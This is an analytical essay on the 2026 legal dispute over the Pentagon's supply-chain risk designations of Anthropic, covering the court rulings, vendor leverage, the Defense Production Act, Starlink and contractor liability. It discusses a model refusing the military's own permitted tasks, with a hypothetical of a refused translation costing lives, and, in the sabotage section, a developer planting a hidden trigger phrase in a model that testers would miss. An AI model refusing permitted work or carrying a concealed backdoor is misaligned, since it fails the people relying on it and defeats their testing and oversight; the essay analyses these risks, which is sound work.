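| What the company is owed | No advance hearing under the statute, though the Constitution may require one | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone for an urgent security interest |
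| What the agency may do | Exclude the supplier from the covered purchases, as contractor or subcontractor | The same, for the purchases the determination specifies |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either statute, the agency must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work. Under section 4713, an agency that postpones the notice must give it as soon as practicable and then consider the company's reply. It must also review each exclusion every year.

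Neither statute allows an agency to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his post. He never withdrew it, though, and the court noted that he could have enforced it by quietly giving contracts to other companies.

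Hegseth did not give Anthropic 30 days to respond under section 4713, so the exclusion depended on the exception for urgent cases. That urgency is hard to reconcile with his decision to let the Pentagon keep using Claude for months. He could argue that he needed to stop new projects from adopting Claude while staff removed it from old ones, but 30 days is short compared with the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed itself.

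### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March over the President's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

By then the government had changed its account of the danger. Michael had declared on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk in future versions of the model. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press to keep its models sound.

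Lin held that this was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the sanctions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed them even without the speech. Lin relied on the officials' own words to find the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had listed the company's public statements as part of the risk. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years without calling them a danger.

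Courts usually give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer choosing a contractor. Lin thought these sanctions went well beyond choosing a contractor, because they covered the whole government and every military contractor's private dealings with Anthropic. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it fair notice and a chance to answer. Being officially labeled a national-security risk harms a company's reputation, and Anthropic also lost the right to compete for contracts. The government therefore needed an emergency to justify acting before it heard from the company. Lin found none, because the Pentagon decides when to install any new version of Claude. At a hearing, Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's central claim, which rested on a mistake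 about how Claude runs on military systems.

Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment, which Pentagon regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

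Lin ruled against Anthropic in part, rejecting its claim that the President had exceeded his powers and ruling for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force throughout. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On 25 September, the same panel upheld it by two votes to one.

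Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He relied mainly on the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude, and also on the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation.

Whether this counts as a supply-chain risk depends on the definition. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies that opposes the ruling, explains how Katsas read that definition. In that reading, to "manipulate" a product means to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" means to decline to grant or allow. Neither word requires a bad motive, and the majority cared about what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it." A company that trains its model to refuse certain requests therefore manipulates the model's design to deny a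 use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Courthouse News. She concluded that Congress wrote the act to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception to commit intentionally subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, so in her view the act did not apply. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

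The statute's wording partly supports each side. In Katsas's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "an adversary" in the older statute, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase like this as covering only acts similar to those before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind support the opposite reading.

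Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because Katsas's covers too much. Almost every commercial AI model has been trained to refuse something. On Katsas's reading, a model that declines to write a computer virus meets the first part of the definition, and so do OpenAI's filters. An agency must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer heavily to the agency on those findings too, the act limits the agency very little.

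Katsas also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. He thought the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly giving Anthropic its reasons and then a fair chance to contest them. On speech, he agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the extract that Reason published, he points out that Anthropic had argued for AI safeguards since its founding, yet the Pentagon made an agreement with it in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei refused the contract term. Henderson did not reach this question, because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone.

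### How both rulings can stand

Anthropic received two designations on the same day, and each court could review only one of them. The D.C. Circuit explains that Congress gave it sole authority to hear challenges under section 4713. Lin could therefore find that Anthropic was not an "adversary" while Katsas found that it was a "person" who might manipulate a product.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them. The President's order to other agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott remain blocked, so a shipyard with Pentagon contracts can still use Claude for unrelated work such as writing job adverts.

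The judges' disagreement over motive is harder to reconcile because they drew opposite conclusions from the same week of events. Katsas explains the timing better. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it unless it accepted all lawful uses, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by agreeing. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that he would have made a deal if the wording was right, regardless of what Amodei had told the newspapers.

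Lin better explains the scale of the sanctions. A customer that can't agree on terms has no need to stop a mortgage regulator from using the product, or to forbid its other suppliers from buying it, so those measures look like punishment. Much of the conflict between the rulings disappears if the Pentagon dropped Claude because of the contract and the administration added the wider sanctions because Anthropic had defied it in public. Some conflict remains because Lin also held that the section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the designation that Katsas upheld.

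Both judges accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin's orders don't require it to use Claude, and Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige it to continue the relationship. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic lapse and bought from OpenAI without declaring Anthropic a risk. Notice & Comment notes that it invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

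The government's best answer is that Anthropic was often a subcontractor. The Pentagon reached Claude through companies such as Palantir, so it could not remove the model just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic. A designation let it exclude Claude from many contracts at once. That was convenient, but Michael did not give it as a reason in his memorandum. The Pentagon could also have told these companies, contract by contract, to use other models. That would have taken longer, though perhaps not much longer than 180 days.

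### Contractors' fears and the appeals

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from trade associations (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In a similar brief in California, trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis" among their members. For example, a contractor that had used Claude to write part of a product did not know whether it could still sell that product to the Pentagon. The associations also feared that the government could do the same to their members without any findings or process.

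They would benefit from weaker government powers over contractors, but the worry is reasonable after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A software company can't tell in advance which licence terms the Pentagon will consider unreasonable. It might drop a sensible safety limit to avoid the risk, or decide not to sell to the military.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the majority's decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent.

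In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, although full courts rarely do so. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. If the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's ruling on retaliation and the D.C. Circuit keeps its own ruling, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

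### Sabotage

The government's case mixes up several things a vendor might do, each of which calls for different evidence and remedies. The most alarming is sabotage, which means secretly making a model work against its user. At a hearing in March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton described the worry that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the Pentagon expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

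There is almost no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The company can't reach a copy of Claude already running on Pentagon systems, and a deployed model doesn't change by itself, so Michael was wrong about interference during an operation and about drift. The Pentagon also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and the government did not claim in court to have found any. In May, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its original argument, as MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reports.

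The government's remaining argument concerned the next version of the model, which a developer could in principle train to give bad answers only when a rare phrase appears. Testers who never tried the phrase would miss the problem. The Pentagon's tests of each new model would probably catch crude tampering but can't rule out a well-hidden trigger.

This is a good reason to be careful with any vendor's model. It has little to do with contractual restrictions, because a vendor that intended sabotage would have an incentive to agree to all lawful uses and avoid attention. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they argued that the Pentagon feared secret changes regardless of its contractual rights, which implies that Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

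Officials did not behave as though they expected sabotage, either. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, which would make little sense if he suspected the company of sabotage. The military also kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran, but this is weak evidence because removing a model in the middle of a war has its own dangers. The administration's interest in a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, is stronger evidence. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that later in the spring, the administration was working out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats while defending the designation in court.

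### A model that declines a task

Refusals are a better-documented problem. According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that Claude had refused some of the department's own tasks, in addition to the prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. If a unit under attack asks a model to translate an intercepted order and the model refuses because of the violent language, the unit loses time it may need to defend itself.

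However, there is little public evidence of harm. The disease agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone there thought the limits were malicious or even careless. Neither court described a military operation that failed because Claude refused to help.

Katsas's argument also leaves a gap between these refusals and the contract. Anthropic's two disputed prohibitions were only in the contract, while the refusals came from training. If Amodei had signed the Pentagon's term on 27 February, Claude would have refused the same requests the next day. Katsas could reply that a company with strong views about certain uses is more likely to train those views into its next model. That is plausible, and Anthropic does train Claude to follow principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom.

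But the Pentagon can guard against this more easily than against sabotage, because its tests should reveal new refusals before it installs a model. An officer also knows to look elsewhere after a refusal, but may act on a confident wrong answer. If tests reveal new refusals, the Pentagon can keep the old version for a while, ask for changes or buy another model. These options also matter legally, because both statutes allow exclusion only when no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

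### Withdrawal of service

A vendor can also stop supplying the military altogether. According to Axios, the Pentagon argued in May that neither it nor its contractors could depend on Anthropic, because the company might cut off service at any time over its "ideological" views.

Anthropic cannot shut off a model that is already installed. It could refuse to provide the next version, stop helping with problems, or end its agreements with companies like Palantir. The installed copy would keep working, but it would fall behind newer models, and the contractor might lose the legal right to use it. The military would probably have months to adjust.

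The Pentagon's evidence that Anthropic might withdraw was the executive's question about an operation. But Amodei had said that the company did not object to that use, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Because these assurances come from the company's current management, a commander may reasonably want something firmer, such as a contract that requires a year's notice and lets the military run its installed copy until the notice expires.

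A vendor that hosts its own model could withdraw much faster. If OpenAI controls its filters as it says, it may be able to block a request during an operation, as Michael wrongly feared Anthropic could. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement on the day it announced Anthropic's designation. It may have trusted OpenAI not to use that power against a lawful operation, or kept a right to override the filters.

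## What leverage vendors have and why they differ

A vendor has leverage when the customer would lose more than the vendor if their deal ended. The customer loses time and money replacing the system, but less when several rivals will supply something similar on the customer's terms. Anthropic lost much of its leverage because OpenAI's agreement on 27 February gave the Pentagon a possible replacement for Claude. When a deal ends, the vendor also loses revenue and perhaps staff and reputation, and a government can punish it in ways an ordinary customer can't.

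Anthropic's leverage was greatest while Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. xAI had signed its own agreement by 23 February, and Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the next day. No public evidence shows that Hegseth was waiting for xAI, but the same threat would have been much riskier for him in January, when he had no other model to turn to.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

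Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.8 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter. At that rate, the contract was worth at most about half of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Even if the newsletter's figure is far too high, the contract was small relative to the company's revenue. Anthropic also earned money when Palantir and other contractors used Claude for Pentagon work, but nobody has published how much.

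The sanctions threatened far more. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the full set would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling and about a tenth of a year's revenue at the first-quarter rate. Anthropic made these estimates for its own lawsuit, so it had a reason to overestimate. But the danger was real, because businesses provide about 80% of its revenue, according to PitchBook (2026), and many large businesses do some work for the military.

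A customer can normally withdraw only its own business. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he would also keep Anthropic from working with any other agency or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. By Anthropic's figures, this raised what refusing would cost the company each year about twentyfold.

Anthropic refused anyway. It could afford to because it had raised $30 billion from investors two weeks before the deadline. A start-up that depended on one military contract for its revenue would have had to sign or go out of business.

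Signing would have had drawbacks too. Anthropic competes for a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, and some of its own joined because of its safety promises. Its reputation suffered with some business customers, but Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the break.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell at the beginning of September. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven and Palantir's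 other work had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The replacement therefore took about seven months, even though the defence secretary had ordered it and several large companies were competing to help.

Palantir built Maven to work with several companies' models, so the Pentagon could replace Claude and keep the map, the data feeds and the approval steps, even though Maven had looked like the hardest system to change. More than 100,000 people use it, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Removing Palantir would be much harder. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. As the integrator, Palantir now probably has more leverage over the Pentagon than any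 company whose model it uses.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact. He named xAI, OpenAI and Google as the new suppliers, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Users who build applications choose among them. Sankar also said the ability to switch models had driven Palantir's commercial growth, so he had a business reason to say the change had caused no disruption.

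Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He had helped bring about the break, and the users were probably comparing new models with a version of Claude that was several months old. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, rather than the replacement models. Neither remark shows whether the new models analyse intelligence as well as Claude did, and the Pentagon has not published a test comparing them.

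Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If this is even roughly right, the military depends heavily on having a capable model, but it matters very little which company made it. A single vendor can therefore demand little on its own, though the leading vendors could demand a great deal if they acted together.

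Vendors would find it hard to use that joint leverage. Each gains by accepting the Pentagon's terms while the others hold out, and an agreement among competitors to refuse them might break antitrust law. The Pentagon could also run an open-weight model such as Nemotron without any developer's continuing cooperation. It would lose some quality, but it could still use AI to plan strikes.

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He said it would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because that model's developer might have fallen behind its rivals.

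### Mythos and what happened to Anthropic's business

Anthropic did better with a product that the government could not easily get elsewhere. On 7 April it announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding flaws in software before attackers do. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it spent substantial resources helping national-security customers at no charge. On 17 April, Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. The NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

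The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's newest model about six weeks after the Pentagon ordered the removal of the company's older ones.

Anthropic failed to turn this interest into a settlement. In early September, Michael posted on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. One likely reason for the lack of a settlement is that officials could use Mythos to secure software without conceding anything about surveillance or autonomous weapons. A product gives its vendor little leverage over a disputed use when the customer wants it for something else. The terms the NSA accepted for Mythos are not public.

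Anthropic's business grew quickly despite the dispute. By mid-2026 its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, about two and a half times the first-quarter rate, according to PitchBook. Investors valued the company at $965 billion (GovConWire, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but there is no evidence that the Pentagon was the reason.

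These results don't prove that the sanctions were harmless, because Judge Lin blocked the widest of them within a month. Anthropic has shown that it can do without the Pentagon's direct business and survive a few weeks of a wider boycott, but the estimate of billions in losses assumed that every sanction would stand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company still warns in the filing of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

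### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it ahead of other orders, if he finds the company capable of doing so. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

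The Pentagon routinely uses this law to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. That would not have helped Hegseth, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude and he wanted the two prohibitions removed.

Since the prohibitions were only in the contract, removing them would not have required Anthropic to alter the model. The government could have ordered it to supply the same Claude under a contract without them, and the act's broad wording about contracts gives some support for this. But under the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, a supplier may reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic has never offered a model without a usage policy, so it could argue that the policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the Pentagon, so the policy looks more like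 a bargaining position than an established term. The government could also try to change its own rules.

An order for a model retrained to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude without its trained refusals is arguably a different product. The best precedent for the government is from March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company did not normally produce. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm and did not object to the product.

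The government would also need Anthropic's engineers. The act excludes employment contracts, so the President could order the company to deliver a retrained model but could not order a particular researcher to stay and build it. Even a willing team might do the work badly. Anthropic could also argue that training a model to express certain values is speech that the government may not compel. Hegseth instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, so the courts did not have to decide any of this.

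His two threats were hard to reconcile. Using the act would have required him to treat Claude as necessary for national defence, but to designate Anthropic he had to find that excluding it was necessary for national security. Lin thought the first threat undermined the second.

But a government can need a product and still distrust its seller. European countries kept buying Russian gas while worrying that Russia would cut it off. Hegseth could have meant that the Pentagon needed Claude for now but should replace it as soon as possible. Even so, forcing Anthropic to supply the Pentagon would have increased the risk that officials later described, because a company working under compulsion has more reason to tamper with the next model. The threats make better sense as bargaining, since each meant Anthropic would lose more by refusing.

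The government can also pressure vendors in ways that don't depend on being a customer. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether this was related to the dispute with the Pentagon. But such an order affects commercial sales, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so it gives the government far more leverage than a $200 million contract does.

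### Starlink in Ukraine

A vendor that runs the service itself can interrupt a military's use of it, which Anthropic could not do with the Pentagon's use of Claude. The best-known wartime example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk switched it on for Ukraine within hours of a request from a Ukrainian minister in February 2022, and Ukraine's army soon relied on it to coordinate artillery and fly drones. Every connection passes through SpaceX's network, so the company can decide where the service works and which terminals can use it.

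In September 2022, Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage to the area around Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet there with sea drones. He refused, and later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown of coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in autumn 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

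SpaceX had this leverage because it operated the network and no rival could offer anything comparable, so Ukraine could not threaten to leave. SpaceX also had little revenue to lose, because it was paying for part of the service and complained about the cost.

The American government responded by becoming a paying customer. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave it a firmer claim to the service than Ukraine had when it depended on Musk's goodwill. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. The foreign minister of Poland, which paid for many of Ukraine's terminals, said that Poland would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Poland had few alternatives, and Musk replied that there was no substitute, though he also said he would never turn Starlink off.

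The Starlink case supports the Pentagon's general worry about suppliers, because one executive limited a military operation while it was being planned. But the Pentagon applied that worry to Anthropic, which it fits poorly. OpenAI's cloud arrangement is more like Starlink's, yet the Pentagon accepted it and also buys AI from SpaceX, which runs Starlink.

A language model is also easier to replace than a satellite network. The Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months, which would not have been enough time for Ukraine to build another Starlink. If several vendors host comparable models, a military can send its requests to a second model when the first stops responding, provided it has tested the second one beforehand.

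### Why vendors accept different terms

Before the dispute with Anthropic, Bowne concluded from his survey and interviews that commercial AI firms generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that its slow, rigid contracting was one of the main obstacles. Since most vendors want this work, the main question is why Anthropic gave it up.

**Revenue from government.** A company that earns much of its income from the state has more to lose by refusing. Palantir, which got more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments, fits this explanation. So does xAI, because SpaceX depends on the government for much of its launch business. In April 2025 the US Space Force assigned SpaceX launches worth an expected $5.9 billion. Google doesn't fit, because it accepted the Pentagon's term with little revenue at stake. Its parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so $100 million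 a year would be about 0.025 per cent of its revenue, an even smaller share than Anthropic's. Google may have had other reasons to avoid a fight, such as its larger government cloud business and the antitrust cases that the Justice Department had won against it.

**Corporate form.** Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal name as Anthropic, PBC, for public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so shareholders would find it harder to sue them for turning down a profitable contract. This makes refusal easier but doesn't require it. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and it accepted the Pentagon's term.

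Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which OpenAI lacks. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust has much to do with safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. If so, their aims matter more than the company's legal form.

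**Founders' aims.** Founders' stated aims are a poor guide to what a company will sign. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to put more weight on safety, and they still control Anthropic. But OpenAI's founders also began with public-spirited aims, and its usage policy prohibited all military use until January 2024. Musk has warned for years about the dangers of AI, and he controls xAI at least as firmly as Anthropic's founders control their company. Anthropic's stated aims are more convincing because it kept to them after the government had told it what would happen if it refused.

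**Staff pressure.** Employee protests did not stop Google or OpenAI from signing in 2026, although Google's staff had succeeded in 2018. Anthropic's managers and employees seem to have wanted much the same thing, so there was no public conflict to show how much influence the staff had. Amodei may have refused partly because he expected researchers to leave if he signed.

**Political ties.** Amodei urged associates to vote against Trump in 2024, and Anthropic opposed the administration on AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. In an internal memo of 27 February, later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting regulation, and for holding to its red lines. He also called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for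 the Northern District of California.

But politics can't explain why Anthropic had the prohibitions, which it adopted before Trump returned to office. Politics also didn't decide whom the Pentagon bought from in July 2025, when it chose Anthropic despite these disagreements and xAI only weeks after Musk's public falling-out with Trump. Political hostility better explains how severe the punishment was. It may also have made each side less willing to trust the other's wording in the last days of the talks, when they were reportedly close to agreement.

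**Hosting.** OpenAI could give up a contractual ban more easily because it expected to control the filters. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov, so without its contract terms it would have had only what it trained into the model. This explanation fits both companies but not Google, which owns its cloud and reportedly agreed to change its filters when the government asks. Control of the servers gives a vendor an alternative to contractual limits only if the vendor wants to limit use.

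Once Anthropic risked losing its place on classified networks, every competitor could gain by accepting the term it had refused. This rivalry helps explain why OpenAI moved so quickly and why the companies did not take a joint position. It doesn't explain why Anthropic kept refusing, since as the established supplier it had more of the Pentagon's classified business to lose than any rival. But that position also gave Anthropic some reason to think the Pentagon would back down.

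The evidence is clearest against corporate form and staff protest as explanations of who refused. Anthropic is the only vendor known to have refused, and the effects of its founders' aims and its lack of control over deployment can't be separated. Nor is it clear how much its wealth mattered, because no poorer company with the same convictions has faced the same demand. It's also hard to tell how far the sanctions influenced the later agreements. Google accepted all lawful uses on GenAI.mil before the sanctions, so fear of them can't be the whole reason for its classified deal in April. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed classified agreements after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and they may have accepted terms they would otherwise have tried to change.

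## Who answers when a use causes harm

A vendor that drops its restrictions to keep a customer may still have to answer for what the customer does. Suppose an officer asks a language model to check a list of targets, the model describes a school as a barracks, and a missile kills the children inside. Their families would find it very hard to sue the American government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over federal employees' negligence, but with exceptions for policy judgements, combat in wartime and harm abroad. American soldiers can't sue the government for injuries they suffer in service either. The company that trained the model has no such immunity of its own, so a lawyer for the families or for injured soldiers would consider suing it.

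### The government contractor defence

In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, because the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

An appeals court threw out the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify its reasoning, but it also approved a defence that military suppliers have used ever since. It held, by five votes to four, that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

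Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness. Congress had protected the government from suits over such judgements, but a jury could second-guess them just as easily by making the contractor pay. The contractor would then raise its prices, so the government would bear the cost anyway. Scalia included the warning condition because a contractor that told the government about a danger might lose the contract, and without the condition it would face no penalty for keeping quiet.

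The defence suits equipment that the military orders to its own design. In *Determan v. The Boeing Company*, for example, a trial court accepted the defence when the makers of an Osprey aircraft were sued over a crash that killed a serviceman.

### Whether a model meets the conditions

AI vendors may have less protection than missile makers because they may have trouble showing that the government specified the feature that caused the harm. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no real interest in that feature, and the manufacturer gets no protection. A standard commercial model is similar, because nobody at the Pentagon decided how it should weigh an old satellite image against a new one. Claude Gov is closer to a custom product, but Anthropic still chose how to train it.

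A vendor can better protect itself from blame for harm by letting the government decide how its system behaves. If OpenAI had accepted the "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed draft, and its model had then helped with something it would otherwise have refused, OpenAI could have argued that the Pentagon ordered that behaviour. Google could make the same argument about any filter it changes at the government's request.

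The Pentagon doesn't have to write the specification itself for the defence to apply. The Supreme Court rejected a version of the defence that would have penalised contractors for taking an active part in the design. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model are more than a rubber stamp, because they show that officials accepted the model's overall performance. They don't show that officials considered the particular behaviour that later caused harm.

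Judging whether a model conformed to its specification is also harder than checking a hatch against a drawing. If the contract requires a model to label 95% of test images correctly, a model that scores 97% conforms even if it mislabels a school, because the Pentagon knowingly accepted some errors. If the contract requires the model to give the date of every image it relies on and the model omits one, the vendor loses the defence. A requirement such as "accurate and reliable" probably isn't precise enough to help the vendor.

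If an unpublished test shows that a vendor's model mistakes hospitals for barracks in poor light, the vendor needs to warn the Pentagon. It doesn't need to warn that language models make things up, because the Pentagon already knows that.

### A usage restriction as a warning

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare could count as part of a warning. A ban alone is a poor warning because it doesn't explain what might go wrong. But Amodei also said the models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could hardly claim that it didn't know of the risk.

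The ban would help Anthropic much less in a suit over a target that an officer approved, because it doesn't cover that use. Anthropic would need to show that it had warned specifically about errors in target lists. The surveillance ban is barely a warning, because Anthropic's main objection to surveillance applies even if Claude works perfectly.

A vendor can give up a restriction and keep the contractor defence as long as it still warns the customer, for example by attaching its test results to a contract that allows any lawful use. It would, however, lose the separate argument that the customer misused the product. A manufacturer can defend itself better if the user ignored a clear instruction, but a vendor that has agreed to every lawful use can't call a lawful use misuse. If the vendor once defended the restriction on safety grounds, the victim's lawyer would also quote those statements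 to show that it knew the danger.

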